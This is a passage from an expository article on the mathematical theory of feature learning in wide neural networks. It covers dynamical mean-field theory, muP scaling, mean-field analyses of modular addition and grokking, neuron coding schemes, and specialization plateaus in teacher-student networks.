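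The trained matrix has disappeared. In its place are the initial matrix and a kernel $\Phi^\ell$, which arises because the learned part of the matrix affects the next layer only through products of activations summed over neurons. The theory needs this kernel and a similar one for the backward signals:

$$\Phi^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\frac1N\,\phi(h^\ell_\mu(t))\cdot\phi(h^\ell_\alpha(s)),\qquad G^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\frac1N\,g^\ell_\mu(t)\cdot g^\ell_\alpha(s)$$

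Each entry compares a layer's response to example $\mu$ at time $t$ with its response to example $\alpha$ at time $s$. With 10 examples and 100 time steps, each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

The two kinds of kernel also determine the neural tangent kernel:

$$K_{\mu\alpha}(t)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t)\,\Phi^{\ell}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t)$$

Here $\Phi^0$ is the similarity of the raw inputs and $G^{L+1}$ equals 1. The output follows the same equation as in the kernel limit, except that $K$ now changes during training.

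### Averaging over the random start

The only remaining randomness is in the initial weight matrices. When a Gaussian matrix multiplies a fixed list of activations, the results are Gaussian and independent across neurons, and the kernel of those activations gives their covariances. This description is complete at the start of training.

Once training begins, the activations are no longer independent of the weight matrix. The backward signal from neuron $i$ reaches neuron $j$ in the layer below through the weight $W_{ij}$ and influences what $j$ learns. The resulting change in $j$'s activation then returns to $i$ through the same weight. This round trip contributes $W_{ij}^2/N$, which is tiny but never negative, so the contributions from all $N$ neurons in the layer below add up instead of canceling, and their total is of order one.

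Response functions measure these echoes. The response function $A^\ell(t,s)$ is the average effect of a small change in a neuron's backward signal at time $s$ on its activation at a later time $t$, divided by $\gamma_0$. Its counterpart $B^\ell(t,s)$ measures how a small change in a neuron's forward input affects its later backward signal.

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive this with a path integral, which sums over every possible history of the network. After they average over the initial weights, each candidate set of kernels and response functions contributes to the sum with a factor $e^{NS}$, where $S$ depends on the candidate but not on the width $N$. As $N$ grows, the set at which $S$ is stationary dominates the sum. In the infinite-width limit, two networks with different random initial weights therefore have the same kernels, although the kernels still change during training.

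### The history of one typical neuron

What remains is a pair of equations for a single neuron in layer $\ell$:

$$h_\mu(t)=u_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha\big[A^{\ell-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)-e_\alpha(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\big]\,g_\alpha(s)\,ds$$

$$z_\mu(t)=r_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha\big[B^{\ell}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)-e_\alpha(s)\,G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\big]\,\phi(h_\alpha(s))\,ds$$

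Here $h$ and $z$ are now single numbers rather than lists. The neuron receives $z$ from the layer above, and multiplying it by the slope of $\phi$ gives the backward signal, $g=\phi'(h)\,z$. The random histories $u$ and $r$ are Gaussian, with covariances $\Phi^{\ell-1}$ and $G^{\ell+1}$. These histories differ from neuron to neuron, and everything else in the equations is the same for the whole layer.

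In each bracket, the term containing the errors represents what the neuron's own weights have learned, and the response function adds the echo. Both integrals run over the past, so how a neuron changes next depends on its history as well as its present state. Huang and Deng therefore describe the result as a process with memory for one "representative" neuron.

The last step closes the circle. The kernels shape the neuron's random inputs, but they are themselves averages over neurons, so the typical neuron has to reproduce them:

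$$\Phi^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\big\langle\phi(h_\mu(t))\,\phi(h_\alpha(s))\big\rangle,\qquad G^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\big\langle g_\mu(t)\,g_\alpha(s)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the random histories $u$ and $r$.

Most of this machinery is unnecessary for a network with a single hidden layer. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023) point out in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks* that the response functions don't appear, and that $u$ and $r$ are constant in time because they come from the neuron's initial incoming and outgoing weights. One can then rewrite the theory as a partial differential equation for the density of neurons, much like the continuity equation for the neuron distribution.

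### Solving the equations

The equations can rarely be solved by hand, since one needs the kernels to find the neurons and the neurons to find the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan alternate between the two:

1. Guess the kernels and response functions of every layer for the whole of training.
2. Combine the kernels into $K$, and solve for the outputs and errors over time.
3. For each layer, draw many random histories $u$ and $r$ with the covariances that the current kernels prescribe.
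4. Solve the two neuron equations for each draw. This gives a sample of neurons with their complete histories.
5. Average products of activations, and of backward signals, over the sample to get new kernels. Average the neurons' sensitivities to get new response functions.
6. Move the old values part of the way toward the new ones, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.

In the experiments, each round moved the values 60 percent of the way, and a network with three hidden layers usually needed about 15 rounds. No step involves a network of $N$ neurons. The sampled neurons affect one another only through the averages.

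Bordelon and Pehlevan compared such a solution with an actual network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons each, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory matched the loss, the kernels and the distribution of preactivations at the start and end of training. The kernels also agreed almost perfectly with the theory in narrower networks, down to a width of about 500.

Only ten images were used because solving the theory takes so much memory and computing time. For $P$ examples and $T$ time steps, memory grows as $P^2T^2$ and computing time as $P^3T^3$. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, a single kernel would have a trillion entries. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate that solving the theory takes less computation than training the network only if $N$ is much larger than $PT$. The derivation also assumes that $P$ and the training time stay fixed while the width goes to infinity, so the theory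 may fail for a network with far more examples than neurons.

### The strength of feature learning

The parameter $\gamma_0$ divides the network's output, so the neurons have to change a lot to produce outputs of the required size when $\gamma_0$ is large, and very little when it is small. Bordelon and Pehlevan multiply the learning rate by $\gamma_0^2$ so that the loss falls at the same initial speed in either case. In the earlier student network with 200 neurons, the output multipliers 0.1/200 and 30/200 would correspond to $\gamma_0=10$ and $\gamma_0=1/30$ if that network's weights started at the size assumed here.

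When $\gamma_0=0$, the integrals vanish from the neuron equations, so the preactivations are Gaussian, the kernels keep their initial values, and the theory reduces to the kernel limit. For small $\gamma_0$, the kernels change in proportion to $\gamma_0^2$, and the relative change in $K$ also grows with the number of layers.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested two simpler approximations, one that kept only this first correction and one that dropped the echoes. They used a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 linear neurons, 100 examples and $\gamma_0=1$. The full theory followed the true loss curve, but neither approximation did, nor did the static kernel. In a similar network with $\gamma_0=1.5$, the version without echoes underestimated how far the kernels moved. So although the influence of one neuron on another vanishes with width, the theory still has to account for the effect of the connections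 between layers.

With linear neurons, everything stays Gaussian, as it does with one hidden layer, so matrix equations give each layer's kernels from those of its neighbors without sampling. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that, at the same $\gamma_0$, kernels change more in deeper linear networks.

For one hidden layer of linear neurons, and training inputs that are all equally long and at right angles to one another, the result fits on one line. Let $y$ be the length of the list of right answers and $E(t)$ the length of the list of errors. Then

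$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\,(y-E)^2}\;E$$

With $\gamma_0=0$, the error decays exponentially. With a large $\gamma_0$, it falls slowly at first and then quickly, because the square root grows as the network learns. The square root is also the size of the activation kernel along the target vector. The kernel stays at 1 in every other direction, so the network learns exactly one feature, the one needed for the task. With $\gamma_0=1$ and $y=1$, the kernel rises from 1 to 1.414, which is the final variance of the weights in the worked example with linear neurons. With $\gamma_0=10$, it would rise to about 10.

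### Tensor Programs and the choice of scaling

Bordelon and Pehlevan concede that their derivation relies on heuristic methods from physics. A good reason to trust it is that Greg Yang and Edward Hu had already reached the same limit by a different method, in the work that produced the plot of city and state vectors. Yang and Hu's framework, Tensor Programs, treats training as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied neuron by neuron, and gives rules for what each step becomes at infinite width. At $\gamma_0=1$ both methods give the same random process for a neuron. The time needed to calculate that process exactly grows exponentially with the number of training steps, but with the alternating procedure it grows only as a power of that number.

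Both methods depend on the same choice of scaling. Pehlevan and Bordelon derive it by letting the weights, the learning rate and the output scale as powers of the width $N$. They then require that the initial size of the preactivations, and the speeds at which the preactivations and the output change, not depend on $N$. The output must therefore have an extra factor of $1/\sqrt N$ compared with the kernel limit. A family of scalings meets these conditions, and all of them produce the same training dynamics. If the learning rate must also be independent of $N$, only one of them remains, the maximal update parameterization (µP) of Yang and Hu.

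This scaling has spread beyond theory because, according to *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, it lets engineers choose settings such as the learning rate on a small model and transfer them to a larger one. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) applies µP to a recent type of sequence model and describes µP's purpose as keeping the changes in every layer's features bounded but not vanishing as the width grows.

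### Later tests and extensions

According to the theory, networks of different widths should train in the same way if they have the same $\gamma_0$. In 2022 Bordelon and Pehlevan tested this with convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. They trained networks with four hidden layers and either 250 or 500 channels, the counterpart of width, to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images. At equal $\gamma_0$, networks of both widths had nearly the same test loss throughout training, and their last-layer kernels aligned with the correct labels at nearly the same pace. Networks with a larger $\gamma_0$ trained faster and changed their kernels more.

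Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the two widths with each other but did not solve the DMFT equations for these networks, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it may sound. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it reports that the loss and kernels matched the theory. With six hidden layers, the losses again agreed across widths, but the kernels of the deeper layers agreed less well. Increasing $\gamma_0$, which strengthens feature learning, made these deeper networks train faster but hardly changed their final accuracy.

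*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) extends the theory to networks that learn two tasks in succession. It tracks the kernels through both stages of training, and each stage has its own feature-learning strength. In networks with one hidden layer, the second stage depends on the first only through the neurons' state at the end of the first stage. In deeper networks, it also depends on the neurons' earlier history.

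For linear networks, Lauditi and colleagues derive a formula for how much training on a first task helps with a second. Suppose the two tasks are identical, the first has unlimited data, and the second has half as many examples as input dimensions. Without the first stage, the test loss on the second task is 0.5. With one hidden layer, the formula gives a loss of about 0.34 after a first stage of strength 1 and about 0.02 after one of strength 10. The first stage doesn't help if the tasks have nothing in common, and it can hurt if it has too few examples. The researchers found patterns consistent with these results on real image data.

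Other researchers are working on the mathematical foundations. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) studies whether training deep networks under µP reaches a best fit. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) studies convergence to a large-scale limit in residual networks, whose layers add corrections to a running signal instead of replacing it. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* reports that features can still form when both width and the number of layers go to infinity, if those corrections are scaled suitably.

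### What the theory averages and what it retains

DMFT tracks kernels and response functions, which are all averages over neurons. Physicists call such population-level quantities order parameters. They are enough to predict the network's outputs. Bordelon and Pehlevan show this for networks of rectifier or linear neurons trained with a penalty on large weights. When such a network has finished training, its output is exactly what regression with its final tangent kernel would give.

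But a kernel can't show which neuron carries which feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on a picture of a cat and 0 on a picture of a dog, and neuron 2 has the reverse. The kernel is ½ between each picture and itself and 0 between the two pictures. If we rotate both pairs of activations by 45 degrees, the cat produces (0.71, 0.71) and the dog produces (−0.71, 0.71). The kernel stays the same, because rotating both pairs by the same angle doesn't change their dot products. So a layer with one neuron for each animal can have the same kernel as a layer in which both neurons respond to both animals.

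The same fact explains why kernels are enough for the theory. A Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction, so rotating it does not change its statistics. If the next layer's initial weights are Gaussian, rotating the activations below it does not change that layer's typical behavior.

Besides tracking the kernels, DMFT has equations for the neurons, which give the probability of every possible history of a neuron's preactivations and backward signals on all the training examples together. In the example with the cat and the dog, this distribution would distinguish the original layer from the rotated one, because the neurons have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two pictures before the rotation, and (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) after it.

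Bordelon and Pehlevan plotted the preactivations of 2,000 rectifier neurons in a trained network with one hidden layer. The distribution was nearly Gaussian when $\gamma_0$ was small, but when $\gamma_0$ was large it was lopsided and had heavy tails, meaning that some neurons responded far more strongly than most. The sampled solution of the theory reproduced this shape, apart from some sampling noise, whereas a kernel would have given only the average of the squared activations.

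The complete solution of dynamical mean-field theory includes the proportion of neurons that respond to cats, so the criticism that the theory keeps only averages holds only for the kernels. The solution doesn't identify which neurons respond to cats, because all neurons in a layer follow the same probability distribution. It also doesn't specify the weight between a particular neuron in one layer and a particular neuron in the next, since it has a separate distribution for each layer.

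### Other theories with similar names

Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory is easy to confuse with DMFTs that average over random training data. Francesca Mignacco and colleagues published one for stochastic gradient descent in 2020, which Bordelon and Pehlevan list among theories of linear classifiers on high-dimensional data. Such a classifier has no hidden layer and therefore no width to send to infinity. Instead, the number of training examples and the number of input dimensions grow together. The theory predicts what happens on a typical data set drawn from a simple distribution, while Bordelon and Pehlevan's takes a particular data set as given. Andrea Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani have since applied the data-averaging approach to large two-layer networks.

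*A simple mean field model of feature learning* uses the factorized approximation, which doesn't take any quantity to infinity. The approximation treats the neurons of a finite-width network as independent draws from one distribution, each subject to the typical effect of the others. Unlike in DMFT, this independence is an assumption, and a network may violate it.

| Theory | What it averages over | What it sends to infinity |
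|---|---|---|
| Mean-field limit with one hidden layer | the neurons, whose combined output drives each of them | the width |
| DMFT of wide networks | the random initial weights, and thereby the neurons of each layer | the width, at a fixed number of examples and a fixed training time |
| DMFT for high-dimensional data | random training examples | the number of input dimensions and the number of examples together |
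| Factorized approximation | the other neurons in the network | nothing |

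## Do these theories recover features that networks are known to learn?

A distribution over neurons can represent features, but the equations might still fail to produce the ones that real networks learn. The best test is a task for which researchers already know what a network learns. The most studied is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. With $p=23$, for example, 15 plus 12 makes 4. The network receives the two numbers as separate symbols that don't indicate their size or order, and has to pick the answer from $p$ possibilities.

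### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) that had learned modular addition. They found that the networks turn addition into rotation. Place the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where the whole number $k$ is a frequency: it sets how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which trigonometric identities make possible with products of sines and cosines. A candidate answer $c$ gets the score

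$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is right.

One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. With $p=23$ and $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.96. If the network averages the scores for frequencies 1, 5 and 7, the right answer still scores 1, but no wrong answer scores more than 0.45, because waves of different frequencies largely cancel everywhere else.

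These transformers also show grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improves. Nanda and colleagues found that the inside of the network changes gradually, as it first memorizes, then builds the rotation circuit, and finally removes the memorizing components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on circuits, describes a later explanation in which a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete, and the outcome depends on how efficient each is under weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

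Networks with one hidden layer, which are easier to describe with a neuron distribution, learn similar features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network of 512 rectifier neurons on the task with $p=23$. A trained neuron's incoming weights follow a cosine wave of a single frequency when plotted against the input number. Its outgoing weights follow a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase shift. All 11 possible frequencies occur in the network (there are 11 rather than 22 because frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give the same cosine).

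The algebra is simplest for neurons that square their input. Write $\omega$ for $2\pi k/p$ and $\varphi$ for the shift, or phase, of the incoming wave. The square of $\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\varphi)$ contains the product of the two cosines, and

$$2\cos(\omega a+\varphi)\cos(\omega b+\varphi)=\cos(\omega(a+b)+2\varphi)+\cos(\omega(a-b))$$

The first term on the right contains the required sum at twice the original phase, which is why the outgoing wave must be shifted twice as far. The second term is noise that cancels only when many neurons of the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, and He and colleagues observed this spread. Even then, the squares of the individual cosines leave two false peaks, at $c=2a$ and $c=2b$. These are half as high as the peak at the right answer, so the network's answer is still correct.

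No single neuron in this network computes the sum reliably. The computation works because every frequency is present and the phases within each frequency are balanced. Both conditions depend only on how the neurons are distributed, so a theory of that distribution could in principle describe the algorithm completely.

### A transition in the neuron distribution

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated such a distribution for modular addition. Their network has one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. Training minimizes the squared error on all $p^2$ sums in the addition table, with weight decay and random noise added at every step. After long enough training, the weights are random draws from a Bayesian posterior, which balances the fit to the data against a preference for small weights.

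In the mean-field scaling, this posterior splits into independent and identical distributions for the individual neurons. A neuron has incoming weights $w$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-S(w)}$. For a network with a single output,

$$S(w)=\frac{|w|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2N\sigma^4}\Big(\sum_\mu e_\mu\,\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Big)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise, and weight decay sets $s^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$. Large weights make $S$ higher and so less probable. Activations that line up with the network's remaining errors $e_\mu$ make it lower. As in the mean-field limit of gradient descent, the shared errors and the neuron distribution determine each other, so one has to solve for both together.

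The symmetry of the task simplifies this problem. Adding a constant to an input shifts the answer by the same amount, so the kernel decomposes into waves, one for each pair of frequencies $(k,k')$ in the two inputs. The right answers involve only pairs with $k=k'$, but in the kernel limit all $(p-1)^2$ pairs of nonzero frequencies have equal weight. A network in this limit cannot favor the relevant pairs, so it memorizes in a fairly exact sense, needing on the order of $p^2$ examples, essentially the entire table.

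Outside the kernel limit, let $r$ be the strength of the wave of frequency $k$ in a neuron's weights, taken to be equal for the two inputs. The formula of Rubin and colleagues then becomes a separate problem for each frequency:

$$S_k(r)=p\Big(r^2-u\,a^2r^4+\tfrac{\gamma}{3}\,r^6\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned, $u$ grows as the noise falls, and $\gamma$ is the strength of an additional penalty on very large weights. When the noise is high, the lowest point is at $r=0$, and the neurons fluctuate around it without carrying any wave. As the noise decreases, a second minimum at large $r$ sinks until it is level with the first, and neurons then start to occupy it.

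Rubin and colleagues compare this to the condensation of water. Compressing vapor makes droplets form, which relieves the pressure, so vapor and liquid coexist for a while. In the network, neurons that learn a useful wave reduce the error $a$, which makes the others less likely to learn it. The neuron distribution therefore becomes a mixture, with one part near zero and another at the new minimum. The part near zero disappears only when the noise falls further.

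For 1,000 neurons and $p=401$, the mixture appears when the noise strength $\sigma^2$ falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the unlearned part of the target shrinks from practically all of it to about 70 percent. These numbers come from solving the theory's equations. Rubin and colleagues trained no modular-addition networks to check them, and say only that the results are consistent with experiments that Andrey Gromov published in 2023.

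Their quantitative test used a different task, in which the target depended on the inputs only through their projection $z$ onto one direction. The target was $z-0.3\,(z^3-3z)$, a straight line plus a cubic correction. In the basic setup, the network had 700 neurons with a smooth, S-shaped activation function and was trained on 3,000 examples of 150 numbers each. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 such networks and measured how far each neuron's weights pointed along the relevant direction. The resulting 140,000 neurons were enough to estimate even the probabilities of rare values. The theory predicts a distribution with a single peak at zero before the transition and additional peaks near 1 and −1 at the transition. The measured distributions agreed well with both predictions, and the agreement improved as the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples grew together. The networks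 began to learn the cubic part at a noise strength of about 0.18. Rubin and colleagues estimate that a network in the kernel limit would need around 500,000 examples to learn it.

This theory describes networks that have finished training, so its transition happens as the noise, the width or the amount of data changes, whereas grokking usually means a change over time. The theory also replaces sums over examples with integrals, which removes the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. Rubin and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with only 600 examples and a stronger cubic term. Networks with 2,800 neurons did not show the transition, while narrower ones developed the extra peaks. At 700 neurons, the test loss dropped sharply after a long plateau. These results support a link between the transition and grokking but don't predict when a given network will grok.

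### Would the algorithm have come for free?

In April 2026, two proponents of mean-field methods argued on an online research forum that if nobody had reverse-engineered modular addition, a mean-field analysis would have revealed the Fourier mechanism (the use of waves and rotations) with no extra effort. They said the analysis by Rubin and colleagues was a complete explanation, that experiments had confirmed it to very high precision, and that it predicted the fraction of the data at which generalization begins. The last two claims are wrong for modular addition, because the precise fit was for the cubic task, and a network trained on the whole addition table has no data fraction to predict.

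The claim about the mechanism is more plausible, because the waves follow from the symmetry of the task, and a theorist who had never heard of Nanda and colleagues' result would probably have tried them. But symmetry alone does not produce a learned feature, since the same waves describe the kernel limit, where no neuron carries any of them. The mean-field calculation adds the transition at which neurons develop strong waves, and the finding that a neuron's waves for the two inputs appear together at the same frequency. It obtains both results without anyone specifying what an individual neuron should do.

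Some of the rest came from the choice of model. Neurons that square their input produce the required products of cosines automatically. Some term like the $r^6$ penalty is necessary, because otherwise $r^4$ would outgrow $r^2$ and the formula would favor infinitely large weights. Rubin and colleagues chose a version that keeps the frequencies from interacting, so the formula allows a neuron to carry several waves at once. Once the part of the distribution near zero has disappeared, a typical neuron would carry nearly all of them, but the neurons that He and colleagues examined carry one each. A more natural penalty on individual weights would couple the frequencies, and Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for it, though only with a further approximation.

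The calculation also averages over the outgoing weights, so its result doesn't include the doubled phase that makes a neuron's output point to $a+b$. The theory recovers the waves in the first half of the algorithm but not the relation that connects them to the answer.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive both the single frequency and the phase relation from the network's margin instead. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one, on the example where this difference is smallest. With a very weak weight penalty, the best network is the one with the largest margin for a given total size of its weights. Morwani and colleagues proved that each neuron in such a network uses one frequency, that the phases of its two incoming waves add up to that of its outgoing wave, and that every frequency has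 at least one neuron. The proof applies to networks trained on the entire addition table, with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons that each square their input.

The proof begins with the contribution of a single neuron to the average margin. Apart from a constant, this is

$$\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ give the strength of each frequency $j$ in the neuron's weights for the two inputs, and $\hat w$ in its outgoing weights. The sum of all the squared strengths is limited. Suppose that a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies. Each strength falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so each product falls by a factor of about 2.8, and the two products together come to only 71 percent of what one frequency would have given. Frequencies compete for a neuron's limited weights, and this is the competition that Rubin and colleagues' penalty left out.

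Morwani and colleagues then show that the best network consists entirely of such best neurons, combined so that all the examples have the same margin. The result is close in spirit to a mean-field theory, since it specifies which kinds of neuron may occur and how they must balance, but not where each one is. It also shows that fitting the data is not enough to select the waves, because other weights fit the complete table without any simple pattern of frequencies, though with a smaller margin.

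The proof depends on an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with this penalty, the results matched the prediction almost exactly. In rectifier networks with the ordinary squared penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90 percent of the sum of a typical neuron's squared incoming weights, so the pattern was still present but less pure. Morwani and colleagues also prove similar results for other algebraic tasks, including sparse parity, on which some simpler mean-field descriptions fail.

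Neither analysis determines which frequency each neuron will use. He and colleagues traced the choice to the initial weights. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that wins is initially the strongest and has the best-aligned incoming and outgoing phases. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism and note that earlier mean-field accounts of modular addition had not explained the competition in networks with finitely many neurons.

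A mean-field theory can give the probability that a neuron learns each frequency, but not which frequencies a particular network will learn. When a network trains on the complete table, all 11 frequencies for $p=23$ are equally likely by symmetry. If its 512 neurons chose independently, each frequency would get about 47 of them, plus or minus 6 or 7, and practically no network would miss one. With 20 neurons, the same calculation leaves one or two frequencies without a neuron on average, though independence is a poor assumption for so small a network. The missing frequencies would depend on the random initial weights, so the theory could not identify them without those weights.

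Rubin and colleagues and Morwani and colleagues also knew the Fourier solution when they began, so it is hard to know what anyone would have found without the earlier discovery. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) describe theories of this kind as mathematically cumbersome and mostly limited to shallow networks. They propose a shortcut that compares a few candidate patterns for each layer, such as a group of neurons that each specialize in one feature, and selects the one that gives a good fit with the least departure from random weights. The shortcut predicts how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the problem, but the theorist has to propose the candidate features.

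### Neurons trained alone

The same forum post also reports a direct test of whether neurons affect one another only through their combined output. The researchers trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a function of two input numbers. Each neuron has two incoming weights, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane, and the trained neurons formed a clover-leaf shape. The researchers then froze the network and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each separately and from its own random start. Together the new neurons formed the same shape, and a network made up of them had nearly the same loss as the original. When the frozen network was closer to the kernel limit, the new neurons did not reproduce its distribution.

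This is good evidence for the theory's account of wide networks, but the experiment uses a two-dimensional toy problem and is reported informally, without full details. It also starts from a network that has already learned the task, so it confirms that the clover leaf sustains itself but does not predict the clover leaf from the task alone.

### Which code for which activation function?

van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, derived a prediction about individual neurons that researchers had not already read off from trained networks. They used the $1/N$ output scaling and Bayesian training, and let the number of examples go to infinity together with the width. A neuron's code, in their terminology, is the set of classes that activate it. They worked out which codes should appear for three activation functions, and tested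 the answer on a toy task with three classes, containing a half, a quarter and a quarter of the examples.

With linear neurons, the theory predicts that every neuron responds to all the classes, with strengths that follow a bell curve. With S-shaped activation functions, the neurons divide into a few large groups, and all the neurons in a group have the same code. In a network of 500 neurons, three groups responded to two classes each, and a fourth, much smaller group responded to all three. The theory correctly predicted the share of neurons in each group, including the small one. The codes also depend on seemingly minor details. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky lowered the target value for the wrong classes from 0.5 to 0.1, the small group disappeared and neurons that responded to a single class emerged.

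In rectifier networks, by contrast, just three of the 500 neurons carry class information, one for each class, while the rest respond in much the same way to every input. In the theory, the activations and outgoing weights of these outliers both grow as $\sqrt N$, so their product grows as $N$ and offsets the factor $1/N$ in the output. One smooth distribution over all the neurons therefore could not describe the network, so van Meegen and Sompolinsky gave each outlier its own equations and used a common distribution only for the remaining neurons.

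The kernels of the three networks look much alike, so a theory that tracked only kernels would have missed the difference.

The predictions still describe the population of neurons, not which neuron learns which code. In networks with two hidden layers and S-shaped activations, neurons in the first layer kept changing their codes as noisy training continued. The set of codes stayed the same, and after van Meegen and Sompolinsky reordered the neurons, the late network matched the early one. In the last hidden layer, each neuron kept its code, but the theory gives every neuron the same chance of receiving any particular code.

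On handwritten digits from 0 to 2, networks of 100 neurons trained on 100 images developed the predicted codes, which also appeared on new images. Results on photographs were weaker. A network with an S-shaped activation function, trained on 100 images from three classes of CIFAR-10, showed clear codes on those images but not on new ones. A larger network of the same type, trained on all 50,000 images and all ten classes, reached an accuracy of only 45 percent, and its codes carried over to new images to varying degrees. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky adjusted the weight penalty to the size of the data set, an uncommon practice that may explain why nobody had noticed these codes before.

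Their definition of a code sorts neurons by the labels to which they respond, and the trainer supplies those labels. The theory therefore does not predict features that have no label, such as edges and textures, which a network also needs to recognize photographs well.

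## When does a description by a few averages break down?

The three neurons that carried the class information in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's rectifier networks had specialized. Specialization is the stage of training at which individual neurons align with particular features instead of sharing a weak common alignment. It is a hard test for any theory that replaces the neuron distribution with a few order parameters, because an average describes each neuron fairly well when they all behave similarly but poorly once their behavior differs.

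### The plateau and its end

Physicists worked out the basic picture in the 1990s with small teacher and student networks. The teacher has fixed weights and labels random inputs, and the student learns from a new example at each step. Both are soft committee machines, which have one hidden layer and outgoing weights all fixed at the same constant, so only the student's incoming weights change.

Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* presented an analytic solution for two-layer networks trained in this way. Its variables are overlaps, the dot products of two neurons' incoming weights, which can be scaled to equal 1 when the weights point the same way. If each network has three hidden neurons, there are nine overlaps between a student neuron and a teacher neuron, and six among the student neurons (counting each neuron with itself). Fifteen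 equations, one for each overlap, therefore describe training without tracking individual weights, however many inputs the networks have. According to Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, the method works for any number of hidden neurons and becomes exact as the number of inputs grows.

The student's error drops early in training and then hardly moves for a long time. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, recount how Saad and Solla explained this plateau. On the plateau, every student neuron has nearly the same overlap with every teacher neuron, so a single number describes all nine overlaps. Gradient descent updates identical neurons identically, so they would never separate. But the random initial weights leave small differences between the student neurons, and these grow exponentially. A difference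 that grows as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ reaches order one after a time $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$, so reducing the initial difference $\delta$ from a hundredth to a ten-thousandth only doubles the wait. Eventually each student neuron turns toward one teacher neuron, and the error falls again.

The length of the plateau depends on the training method as well as the task. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are correlated. Natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step to how strongly the weights affect the output, had no plateau at low learning rates. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* reports that optimized learning rules escape the plateau quickly, and attributes this to a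 mechanism that amplifies random fluctuations.

Specialization also depends on the amount of data. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* finds that with two hidden neurons, specialization grows continuously from zero once the number of examples passes a critical value. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* finds that in large networks it sets in abruptly. While such a network is unspecialized, its error on new examples stays at $1/3-1/\pi$, or about 0.015, even with more data. Once the neurons specialize, the theory needs at least two student-teacher overlaps, one between a student neuron and its own teacher neuron and one between that student neuron and the other teacher neurons.

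Saad and Solla's equations can follow specialization because they track the overlap of every pair of neurons instead of averaging over the pairs. However, the number of equations grows with the square of the width, reaching about 1.5 million for two networks of 1,000 neurons each.

A theory that averages over neurons can still reproduce plateaus in the error if the target has only one feature. Berthier and colleagues studied a wide network whose target depends on the input through a single direction, so the neurons don't have to divide several features among themselves. Rotating the neurons around that direction doesn't change the loss, so the mean-field description needs only a few numbers per neuron. If the outgoing weights learn much faster than the incoming ones, the error falls in steps separated by plateaus, and each step adds a polynomial term of higher degree to the network's approximation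 of the target. The researchers proved this sequence in special cases and supported it elsewhere with simulations and heuristic arguments.

### Nine neurons out of 512

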